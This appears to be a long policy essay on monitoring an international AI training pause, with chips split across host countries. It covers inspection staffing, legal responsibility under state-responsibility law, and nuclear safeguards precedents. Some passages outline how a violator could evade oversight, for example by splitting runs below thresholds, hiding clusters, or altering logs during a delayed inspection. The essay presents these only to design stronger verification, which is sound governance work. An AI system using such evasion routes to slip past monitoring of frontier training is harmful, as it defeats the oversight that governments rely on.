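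Companies also have their own reasons to use many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Jakub Kryś and colleagues, puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 MW in 2025 and cites projections of 5 GW or more by 2030. That much electricity is hard to obtain in one place, so they expect developers to train across more data centres. An inspectorate may therefore have to cover many sites even if nobody adopts split custody.

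Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training will make oversight harder. Regulators have relied on large training runs being easy to notice and concentrated in a few companies. A developer could evade a reporting limit by splitting a run into parts that each fall below it, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Cloud companies might recognise the parts from how much data they exchange and which addresses they send it to, but only if the companies shared their records. In one of the decentralised runs the paper describes, the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes, so there might be little traffic to recognise.

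Split custody could make this sharing easier if the hosts required operators to keep compatible records and gave the inspectorate access to all of them. A project under split custody also has an owner who can be ordered to stop, unlike a training project run by a network of volunteers. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training doesn't reduce the computation needed, so controls on chips remain useful.

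*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. This is a serious objection to a general ban on training, but a weaker one to controls at declared sites, where inspectors already know about the chips and can limit the links between them.

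An inspectorate could save money by covering only the largest clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends this, along with careful protection of trade secrets. According to the paper, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing such secrets. But under split custody, the size threshold would have to apply to a project's total number of chips. If the inspectorate covered only buildings with more than 50,000 chips, a project could escape inspection by replacing four sites of 100,000 chips each with twelve of about 33,000. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this by treating chips networked to work together as one cluster, even if they are in different places.

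### The case for fewer sites

Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips into facilities that inspectors can watch continuously. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

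States would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters, and would update their register of chips at least every 90 days. They would normally give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft doesn't set a maximum number of sites, but it forbids states from using so many that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the treaty's technical body order further consolidation.

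The main reason for consolidation is that current chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring. Inspectors therefore need physical access, which is practical when there are few facilities. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a state starts racing to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think it might eventually be possible to monitor chips without gathering them. They cite an estimate that good enough hardware would take two to five years to develop, after which existing chips would need to be replaced or retrofitted.

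The draft's very low limit makes continuous monitoring essential. At the speeds assumed for the 400,000 chips, a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so monthly visits would be almost useless against a new run. The draft requires continuous verification at declared facilities, using some combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated computations. If these can't show that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

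This kind of concentration is compatible with split custody. Each state gathers the chips on its own territory, and private owners keep their property. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay in place if their owners can secure them and fit monitoring equipment, while clusters below 1,000 must move into larger facilities. All four sites in the allied layout could therefore stay open. The draft would mostly eliminate small sites, which cost the most to inspect per chip.

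Other proposals would concentrate the chips much further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one highly secure facility in a neutral location, with a monopoly on advanced AI development. They wanted constant oversight of training, so that staff could abort a run that showed dangerous capabilities. They also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more varied research, but acknowledged trade-offs in security and control.

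Some advocates of concentration would let every member government monitor the shared sites, and let a large enough minority shut them down remotely. With a threshold of 30 per cent, for example, any four of twelve members could order a shutdown, so a violator and its allies couldn't block one just by outvoting the others. Building the sites far from cities would also put fewer people at risk if a government attacked one as a last resort.

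A single site shared by all the parties is the easiest to monitor, because everyone can send staff to the same place and nobody has to compare records from several countries. Running it would be much harder, because the parties would have to settle disputes over research, staff and access in one institution, and any of them might try to take its discoveries home. They would also have to agree on a location, and whoever physically controls the site could gain an enormous advantage.

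### What a single site gives its host

Inspectors would probably notice very quickly if the host of a pooled site threw them out. But if the host could use the chips and the checkpoint, it could still finish the example run in seven days, so easier detection doesn't help much if the other parties need a month to respond.

Dividing the chips equally among N hosts gives the other governments more time to respond to a breach, because one host acting alone would need about 7.2 × N days to finish the run. If the other governments need 30 days to confirm a breach, agree on a response and carry it out, there must be at least five hosts, or at least nine if they need 60 days. Putting two sites under the same host wouldn't give them more time, because that host could seize both.

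On these assumed figures, it seems better to use a few large sites, each under a different host. With five sites, the inspectorate would need 90 people, compared with 50 for one site and 160 for twelve, and one host would need 36 days to finish the run. If two of the five hosts colluded, they would have 40 per cent of the chips and could finish in about 18 days, which would eliminate the margin.

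If remote switches reliably disabled every chip after a seizure, there would be less reason to spread the chips out. But, as with Plan A's "continue" messages, the inspectorate would have to make sure that the host hadn't tampered with the switches beforehand.

### Finding undeclared sites

If every large cluster has to be in a declared facility, finding one anywhere else proves a violation, but inspectors still have to know where to look. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are hundreds or thousands of data centres above 5 MW, enough to power about 1,850 AI chips at the per-chip rate used earlier. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, and some sites handle classified government work. At four visits a month, inspecting 1,000 sites once each would take more than 20 years. The inspectorate therefore needs evidence that narrows the search to a few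 suspicious sites.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone won't account for every chip.

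Their draft combines these records with reports from owners, electricity data and interviews with people such as technicians and cooling engineers. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, for example, because its power supply could serve a large data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds infrared images and information from companies that supply other specialised equipment for data centres.

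MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) finds that large undeclared distributed training runs would be feasible, at a cost. It recommends extending the registration rule, which counted only computing power, to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in sixteen H100s. This would cover some clusters with less computing power but a lot of memory. By MIRI's estimate, the change would nearly double a violator's costs and force it to use about five times as many locations. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has tried.

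Consolidating chips at the start would leave a violator with fewer to hide. An operation on this scale would still need many technicians who could reveal it, and the draft treaty would offer whistleblowers legal protection and asylum. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected undeclared site, might then find evidence linking that site to the others. MIRI concludes that these methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

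That conclusion depends on inspectors getting access. Under the draft, each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year and would have to open the site within 24 hours. If a state had 200 equally suspicious buildings and one hid a cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a year. Good leads would improve the odds, but every challenge inspection would need the consent of the treaty's executive council. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory.

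## Who answers for a site

Inspectors who get into a site still need someone to explain what they find. A government that keeps its companies' chips at home can send in the police, order a company to produce its logs, and answer to other governments for the result. Split custody divides these powers among several parties, and each could truthfully refer inspectors to another.

### Five parties and their duties

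If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same training limits as MIRI's draft treaty. Its writers say they are not well versed in international law and offer it only as an illustration. Each state would answer for activity "within its jurisdiction" and would have to declare its large clusters, open them to inspectors, and report and halt any forbidden run it discovered.

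That wording is clear enough when a domestic company runs a domestic site. When the site and the company belong to different countries, it could mean either country or both. A state has authority over what happens on its territory and can also make rules for its own companies' conduct abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on both kinds of authority, covering systems trained in a country's territory or by companies with headquarters there. But a state can't send its officials to enforce its rules in another country without that country's consent.

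| Party | What others can ask it to do | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Declare the site, admit inspectors, keep meter readings, halt a forbidden run | Authority over its territory, and its duties under the pause agreement |
| Operator's home state | Order the company to preserve its logs and explain an anomaly | Authority over its own companies, and its duties under the agreement |
| Owner of the chips | Account for every chip and let inspectors open the servers | Its lease with the operator, the host's law and any export conditions |
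| Holder of the weights | Say where each checkpoint is and lock it | Its contract with the operator, and the law of the state where it is based |
| Inspectorate | Compare the records and certify a halt | The powers that the agreement gives it |

### A rise in power overnight

Suppose a site in country A has 100,000 chips during a pause. A company from country B runs the site with leased chips that are subject to country C's export rules. The company's customer, an AI developer, holds the model weights. The site's power load usually falls to 135 MW at night, when there is less permitted work. One night it rises to 270 MW at 1 a.m. and stays there until 7 a.m.

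The cause may be harmless, such as a large batch of inference that the developer scheduled for hours when electricity is cheap. But at the rates assumed for the example project, the extra power would supply about 50,000 chips, which could perform 10²³ operations, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, in 83 minutes. Finishing the last tenth of the example run this way would take about 230 nights.

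A's grid company sees the rise in power use first. A's police can enter the building under A's own law, unless A has promised to stay out. The inspectors can enter if the agreement gives them that right, and A has to make sure the guards let them through. Officials from B and C need A's consent to enter. The logs may be at the company's head office in B, where A's police have no authority.

| Party | What it has the next morning | Whom it can point to |
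|---|---|---|
| Country A | Meter readings and access to the building | The company, which has the logs |
| The company | A record of whose job ran and on which chips | The developer, which wrote the job |
| Country B | Power over the company's head office | Country A, where the site is |
| The chip owner | Serial numbers and a lease | The company, which controls the machines |
| The developer | The code and the checkpoints | The company, which decides when jobs run |
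| Country C | Export records and control over future shipments | Country A, which supervises the site |
| The inspectorate | A right to inspect, but not yet any logs | All of the others |

This confusion can arise without anyone in the table lying. An honest company could settle the matter within hours by producing the log and letting the inspectorate re-run a sample of the work, but a dishonest one could use the confusion to gain a few days to alter the log or move a checkpoint. Under the open national layout, A and B would be the same country, so one government could secure both the building and the logs.

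C's leverage works too slowly to help that morning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes allowing only states with certified AI regulation to import advanced chips. This would give A a reason to supervise its sites properly, but A could lose only future deliveries, and the chips already in the building would keep working.

### Whose act was it?

If the company did resume training, the other governments will want to know which state broke the agreement. The general rules for deciding this are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles were written by a United Nations body of legal experts and are not a treaty. Their basic rule is that a state is responsible for what its own organs do. The International Court of Justice has called this rule customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

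A state commits a wrong if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Articles 4 to 8 cover the cases of attribution that matter most at a data centre:

- Article 4 covers every state organ, down to a local police officer. If A's police turn inspectors away, A has turned them away.
- Article 5 covers other bodies to which the law gives governmental powers. If A's law lets the company's guards search and detain people, A answers for how they use those powers.
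- Article 6 covers officials whom one state lends to another. The borrowing state answers for them only if they exercise its authority under its exclusive direction.
- Article 7 makes the state answer even if its officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. A couldn't disown a regulator who erased the meter readings.
- Article 8 covers private people and companies when they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

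The rule on lent officials matters for exchanged custody because one state's staff might work on another's territory. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles discusses Swiss police who carried out border functions in Liechtenstein under a 1923 treaty. They worked under Swiss law with Liechtenstein's consent, so Switzerland remained answerable for them. B could likewise post its own officials at the site in A and would have to answer for what they did.

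The company falls under Article 8, which sets a demanding test. According to the commentary, a state doesn't normally answer for private conduct, and owning the company doesn't by itself change that. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had funded and supplied, the International Court of Justice held that this support was not enough and that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. A rival that accused B of secret training would similarly have to prove that B ordered or controlled the job. Otherwise the training might not count as an act of any state.

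The parties can avoid this problem by requiring states to prevent violations. Under the draft treaty, a state must not "permit" anyone in its jurisdiction to train above the limits. If a company does so, the state is at fault for failing to stop it, and nobody has to prove that the state ordered the training.

### When several states are at fault

A government that failed to stop the company would gain little legally by blaming another government. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can pursue any of them, as long as it doesn't recover more than its loss. If the states committed separate wrongs, each is responsible for its own.

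The host's position is close to Albania's in the *Corfu Channel* case. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, but the Court held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The Commission points out that nobody suggested reducing Albania's responsibility because of Yugoslavia's part. If the agreement obliged A to stop forbidden training, A couldn't excuse its failure by showing that B had failed too.

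The closer precedent for a jointly run project is Nauru, which Australia administered on behalf of itself and two other states. Nauru sued Australia alone, and the International Court of Justice let the case proceed. Australia then settled for an amount equal to the whole claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute. A state with a complaint about a joint AI project might therefore be able to pursue one member and leave the members to divide the cost among themselves.

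States can also agree on a special rule in advance, as the convention on damage from space objects does for collisions that harm a third country. That country can claim full compensation from either launching state, and the two then share the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. An equal division would suit a site where the records are too poor to distinguish A's failure from B's.

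Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another break international law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A host that supplies land and power for another government's forbidden run might therefore avoid checking its own meters. An express duty to monitor would remove this incentive.

The other gap concerns runs split between countries. Suppose four sites in four countries each perform 3 × 10²³ operations of a new run. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ is above the draft's limit of 10²⁴, but each host could argue that no forbidden run took place in its jurisdiction because it hosted only a quarter of the operations. The agreement should therefore state that hosting any part of a forbidden run is a breach.

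Money would be a poor remedy for any of these breaches. The law first requires restoring the earlier situation, which here would mean deleting the improved model, and nobody could prove that no copy survived. An injured state may also put pressure on the responsible state by suspending its own obligations, but only those it owes to that state. Resuming training would break its promise to every party, including the innocent ones. Governments would therefore find it hardest to respond lawfully when they couldn't tell who was responsible.

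### When the inspectorate fails

The inspectorate might ignore the power reading or certify a halt that never happened. The Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) make an international organisation answerable for what its officials and agents do when carrying out its functions, even if they exceed their authority. The organisation answers for officials on loan from a government if it has effective control over their conduct. If an American inspector secretly took instructions from Washington about what to report, the United States would probably have to answer for the inspector's conduct.

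These rules apply only to an organisation with its own legal personality under international law. Two rivals might prefer a joint commission that has no legal personality. The 2001 commentary treats a common organ, such as an authority managing a boundary river, as acting for both states. If such a commission issued a mistaken certificate, both rivals could therefore be responsible for it, including the one it misled.

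An organisation is responsible only if it has also breached an obligation of its own. If the agreement only allows the inspectorate to investigate alarms, nobody is clearly at fault when it doesn't. A fixed duty to respond would solve that, but the agreement would need to set carefully what happens if the inspectorate stays silent. In the draft treaty, once a state reports a run that needs approval, the inspectorate has 30 days to reply or ask for more time. If it does neither, the run is approved. If the run then proved dangerous, the operator could say it had permission, even though no official had considered the request.

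### A data centre that the host can't enter

A host country can do little about an alarm at a site it has promised not to enter. Estonia keeps copies of vital government data in Luxembourg in case it loses its servers at home. Euronews (2019) described this "data embassy" as no more than a room full of servers, but the room has strong protection under the two countries' agreement, which appears in *Projet de loi* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), a bill before Luxembourg's parliament.

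No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that could endanger safety and requires immediate protective measures. Luxembourg may not search the data, seize the equipment or restrict communications, and Estonia may use any encryption it likes. Luxembourg must also protect the premises from intruders.

Estonia and Luxembourg have described their arrangement differently. Estonia's chief information officer told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The explanatory note to Luxembourg's bill says that the site is not an embassy in law or diplomacy, and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply. The agreement supports Luxembourg's view. It protects a leased space, applies Luxembourg's laws where international and European law leave gaps, and gives no immunity to individuals.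 A and B could also disagree about jurisdiction on the morning after the power rise, and each might conclude that the site was in the other's.

Estonia and Luxembourg avoid some of this uncertainty by dividing the practical work. Luxembourg's government owns the data centre that houses the servers, and Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for their security, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* reports that Monaco launched a similar site there in July 2021. Both sites store government data in a friendly country, and nobody has tried these terms for a large AI cluster or between rivals.

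Under the same terms, A, as the host of an AI site, would lose most of the advantages of custody. It could still read the electricity meter outside the walls, but it couldn't send in the police or cut the data cables. Cutting the power would probably breach A's promise to provide premises in working condition. A might claim that unexplained electricity use was an emergency, but B would reply that it endangered nobody's safety.

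B would break the agreement by using the premises for a forbidden purpose, but the site could finish the example run in 29 days, and the procedure for disputes is slow. Each government has two months to appoint an arbitrator. If any of the three seats is still empty after three months, either government can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill it.

Data embassy terms do have one advantage, which is that they would probably keep B from blaming a private company for what happens at its site. The immunity covers equipment that belongs to the Estonian state, so B would have to own the chips to get the same protection for an AI site. It would probably run them through a government agency, and would then answer for everything the agency did. Negotiators could build on these terms by keeping the host's police out on condition that the inspectorate can enter at any time.

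### Making someone answer

Governments could name one accountable operator for the whole project. It would keep the logs from every site and have to explain any anomaly by a fixed deadline. In the night-time case, the inspectorate would then know whom to call. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* already lists the operator's declaration of its work among the possible checks. The inspectorate would still have to check the operator's logs against other records. The agreement would also need B to guarantee the operator's answers, because international law usually treats a company as separate from its government. According to the 2001 commentary, such a guarantee can make a state responsible where it otherwise wouldn't be.

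As host, A also needs duties that no lease or other contract can override: to keep its meter readings, stop anyone from removing storage drives, and get inspectors inside within a day. Under Article 32 of the 2001 articles, a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach, so a secrecy statute would be no defence. An earlier treaty promising B that nobody would enter is harder to set aside, so the pause agreement would have to say that it takes priority over such treaties. A could also try to use military secrecy as an excuse. The commentary in Article V of *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a treaty might forbid states from treating AI data centres as military facilities.

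This duty would leave owners with weaker protection against theft by the host, and some would refuse to build abroad. It also requires a host government that can carry it out. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It still describes competence, transparency and oversight as realistic goals, and gives China's civil nuclear regulation as an example. A small host with one foreign data centre and no AI regulator might have even more trouble.

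A single access agreement for all the sites would give inspectors the same rights and log format everywhere, and would prevent an operator from moving suspicious work to the host with the weakest rules. But negotiation would be slow because every host would have to accept the same terms. The draft treaty anticipates that details will go into annexes or separate arrangements, as they did for nuclear inspections. That could work here if the annexes covered each building's layout and left the duties to enter, preserve and explain unchanged.

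Certification by the inspectorate would give governments one official answer. The inspectorate would need to be able to report that it couldn't tell, since its staff would otherwise feel pressure to certify a halt on thin evidence or to accuse someone. But under the draft's secrecy rule, it may share information about a declared training run only if it finds a violation, so an inconclusive check would leave other governments with neither a verdict nor the readings. The hosts might also rely on the certificate and stop checking for themselves.

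### The case for overlapping duties

Some overlap between the two authorities is worth keeping, because one of them may fail. A's regulator might be incompetent, or B might protect a favoured company. If both have a duty to act, the other can still catch the problem. They also have access to different evidence. B's company can alter its own logs but not the records of A's grid company, and B can question executives whom A's police can't reach.

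Countries with no connection to the site can also add pressure. Under Article 48, a state that hasn't itself been injured can demand an end to a breach if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to. A pause agreement among many states would probably qualify.

The benefit of overlap depends on whether each authority keeps doing its job. Suppose, using invented rates, that A and B would each follow up an alarm properly 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If only one of them has the duty, 30 per cent of alarms go without a proper response. If both have it, the figure falls to 9 per cent. But if each relaxes because it expects the other to act, and its rate drops to 45 per cent, the figure returns to about 30 per cent. This suggests that a second authority is worth having unless it makes the first much more careless.

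Separate deadlines would make it harder for anyone to wait for someone else. For the night-time case, they might look like this:

1. At once, A sends its meter readings to the inspectorate and stops anyone from taking drives off the site. The company preserves its logs and gives the inspectorate a copy.
2. Within six hours, the company identifies the job and explains the rise in power.
3. Within 24 hours, A gets the inspectors into the building, whether or not the company has answered.
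4. Within 48 hours, B makes the company's head office produce any missing logs. The developer accounts for its checkpoints, and the chip owner lets inspectors open the servers they have selected.
5. Within 72 hours, the inspectorate certifies that no forbidden training took place, reports a violation, or reports that it can't tell and hands over the readings.

A would have to open the door even if the company answered late, and B would have to obtain the logs even if the door stayed locked. Three days is about a tenth of the time this site would need to finish the example run, so the other governments could still respond before it ended. But three days is far too long to prevent a breach of the draft's limit of 10²³ operations, because the extra chips could reach that limit before the night shift had finished checking the meter.

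## What nuclear safeguards with several custodians show

Governments have shared control over nuclear plants since the late 1950s. At the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet monitors lived outside each other's missile factories. These arrangements are the closest thing to a trial of split custody, but their inspectors had the large advantage of looking for heavy objects or material they could weigh.

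### Uranium accounts and chip accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world, mainly by accounting for material. An enrichment plant, for example, takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.71 per cent is the isotope uranium-235. It produces some uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 and leaves a larger amount, the tails, with a lower share. Whatever goes in has to come out, so

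F = P + T and x_F F = x_P P + x_T T,

where F, P and T are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235. If a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, makes a 4.5 per cent product and leaves tails of 0.25 per cent, it should have about 108 kg of product and 892 kg of tails. If the cylinders hold less, someone has made a mistake or taken some. The IAEA's safeguards glossary expects the measurements at an enrichment plant to balance to within about 0.2 per cent.

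An inspectorate could keep a similar account of chip time. The example project's 400,000 chips provide 9.6 million chip-hours a day, and finishing the last tenth of the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 2 per cent of a year's supply. But an operator can report forbidden training as idle time or inference, and unlike diverting uranium, this leaves no missing material for inspectors to detect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Accounting is even less suited to checkpoints, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place.

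The chips themselves are easier to count. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for verification partly on the grounds that frontier AI needs computing on a scale others can detect. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant reports the type, form, amount and location of all its material. The AI version would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory and network equipment, and would go confidentially to an inspectorate.

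Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. A pause agreement would presumably create such a body. She is more optimistic about a public database of news, company announcements and shipping information, which independent researchers could set up without anyone's permission. She places voluntary reports by developers between the two.

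### Former rivals in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both started secret uranium enrichment programmes under military governments. Argentina announced its programme in 1983 and Brazil announced its own in 1987. By then both countries had civilian presidents, who went on to tour each other's plants. In July 1991 the two countries signed the Guadalajara Agreement, which limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

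ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. It has a permanent staff of roughly twenty in Rio de Janeiro, and the two governments lend it inspectors from a pool of up to about a hundred people. The inspectors carry out roughly a hundred inspections a year. During a mission they report only to ABACC's secretariat, and the post of secretary alternates each year between an Argentine and a Brazilian.

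Former rivals have inspected each other for more than thirty years. Each side sends inspectors who understand enrichment and whose own country would suffer if they missed something. But neither country moved its plants, and Brazil still has full custody of its uranium. This suggests that the useful part of exchanged custody may be the rival's inspectors, who could do much of their work at sites in the owner's country.

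The IAEA also inspects Argentina and Brazil, so other governments don't have to rely on the two countries' own assurances. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, which Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991 and which took effect in March 1994, the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings and makes independent measurements and observations. The two inspectorates coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. This guards against two rivals overlooking each other's cheating, which would also be a danger if countries exchanged custody of AI clusters.

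The IAEA has had to accept limits on what its inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil refused to let them look at the centrifuges at the Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect the design. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed that inspectors could check pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered. That worked because uranium has to pass through the pipes. An AI operator could similarly hide its servers behind panels and let inspectors tap the cables, but they would miss training done inside a single server, because its data would never pass through those cables.

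Both countries also kept an exception in the Quadripartite Agreement that allows special procedures for nuclear material used in naval propulsion. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, opened talks with the IAEA on those procedures in 2022. A pause agreement might contain a similar exception for military computing. That exception would be more dangerous, because the operator of an exempt data centre could switch to forbidden training the same day, whereas turning submarine fuel into a weapon takes further work that inspectors might notice.

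ABACC is limited evidence about the United States and China because its inspections began after relations between Argentina and Brazil had started to improve. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980, more than a decade before their inspectors started work. Neither had a bomb or was far ahead of the other. ABACC shows that mutual inspection can make an improving relationship last, but it is much weaker evidence that inspection could start while two powers are racing.

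### Two inspectorates in the same European plants

Euratom, the European atomic energy community, has its own inspectors and unusually strong powers. Its founding treaty of 1957 gives the inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people connected with the material they check. The treaty also makes Euratom the formal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium it covers, while companies keep the right to use and consume them. An AI agreement could separate ownership of chips from their use in the same way, although formal ownership of the uranium wouldn't have helped Euratom much without the right to enter sites and count it.

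Euratom can also act against a company directly. Under Article 83 of its treaty, the European Commission can withdraw a company's nuclear material or, in agreement with the company's government, put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel plant at Lingen in West Germany under outside management for breaking the accounting rules. A similar power over companies that operate AI clusters would avoid some of the delay from dividing duties among a host country, an operator and the operator's home state.

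When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons hoped that Euratom's own inspections would be enough. The Soviet Union objected that this would be self-inspection by a group of Western allies. Under a compromise signed in 1973 and in force from 1977, Euratom continued its inspections and the IAEA verified its findings, partly through independent measurements. China could raise the Soviet objection to a halted American AI project with sites only in allied countries.

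As a result, Euratom and the IAEA duplicated a lot of work. Both sent inspectors to the same plants to check the same material, often with separate instruments and seals, and operators had to make time for both. In April 1992 the two bodies agreed on a New Partnership Approach. They would plan inspections together, share equipment and laboratory work, and assign one inspector to a task that two had done before, a principle known as "one job, one person". The IAEA's inspection effort in Euratom countries fell substantially over the next few years, but the agency kept the right to reach its own conclusions.

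An invented example shows roughly where such savings come from. The example inspectorate needed 80 people for four sites, so two inspectorates that each did the whole job would need 160. If they divided the work equally and each repeated a fifth of the other's checks, each would need 48 people. The total would be 96, or 20 per cent more than a single inspectorate. The two inspectorates would lose some protection, though, by relying on the same equipment.

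Repeating a check is also easier with uranium. If the IAEA doubts Euratom's reading of a cylinder, it can usually weigh the cylinder again the following week. A computation is over by then, so a second AI inspectorate could check the first one's work only by re-running the computation from saved records. The two inspectorates would therefore have to agree on record-keeping before they divided up the work.

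### Shared ownership at Urenco

Urenco comes closest to split custody of a sensitive technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, the company's legal basis, in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it very fast as a gas. The first plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, and a German pilot plant stood on the Dutch site. West Germany didn't open its own commercial plant, at Gronau, until 1985.

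A joint committee of the three governments supervises the collaboration and decides unanimously. Partners who share designs, staff and accounts are unlikely to misjudge each other's enrichment capacity, and none of the three is known to have diverted uranium from a Urenco plant. But Euratom and the IAEA were also inspecting the plants, and Britain had already built nuclear weapons without Urenco, so it's hard to say how much the shared ownership contributed. The three governments didn't treat shared ownership as a substitute for outside inspection.

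Sharing the technology also made it easier to steal. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate documents on a German centrifuge into Dutch. He went home in December 1975 knowing the designs and which companies supplied the parts, and became head of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he hadn't properly received the summons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

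The partnership helped make the theft possible. The documents needed translating because German engineers were sharing them with Dutch ones, and the safety of Germany's secrets depended on how well the Dutch subcontractor vetted its staff. A multinational AI project would have the same weakness at every site with a complete copy of the model. A stolen checkpoint would also be useful sooner, because it can run at once on suitable chips, whereas Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from what Khan brought back.

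Outside inspectors posed a related problem. If they walked through the centrifuge halls, they might learn how to build the machines, but if they stayed out, the operator might rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. Between 1980 and 1983, Australia, Japan, the United States and the three Urenco countries worked with Euratom and the IAEA in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project and agreed on a solution called limited-frequency unannounced access. At plants up to a certain size, inspectors could ask to enter the halls between four and twelve times a year without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. The inspectors would follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipes.

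The two hours between the inspectors' request and their entry gave the operator time to cover sensitive parts, but not to undo the changes needed to make weapons-grade uranium. An AI operator can stop a job and clear the chips' memory in minutes, so an AI version of the rule would need to preserve evidence from the moment inspectors asked to enter, for example by storing fingerprints of the model weights where the operator couldn't erase the record.

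Visits would also need to be more frequent. If a site took 29 days to finish the run, the chance of at least one visit falling within those days would be 28 per cent with four randomly timed visits a year and 63 per cent with twelve.

Nuclear inspectors have another advantage because enrichment scatters microscopic uranium particles that can stay on surfaces for years. Inspectors began testing for these particles after the Hexapartite project. In 2003 the IAEA wiped surfaces in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran hadn't declared. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA found this largely consistent with the evidence, which pointed to Pakistan and so to designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Inspectors can't wipe AI chips to find out what they computed years earlier.

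### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Monitors can sometimes do their job from outside a facility. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each could keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. From July 1988, American monitors lived outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and Soviet monitors lived outside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

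The Americans were at Votkinsk because the plant was still allowed to assemble the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They could patrol the fence and check any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. Up to eight times a year, they could also have the canister of a departing missile opened. They installed a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, to image part of the missile inside its closed canister.

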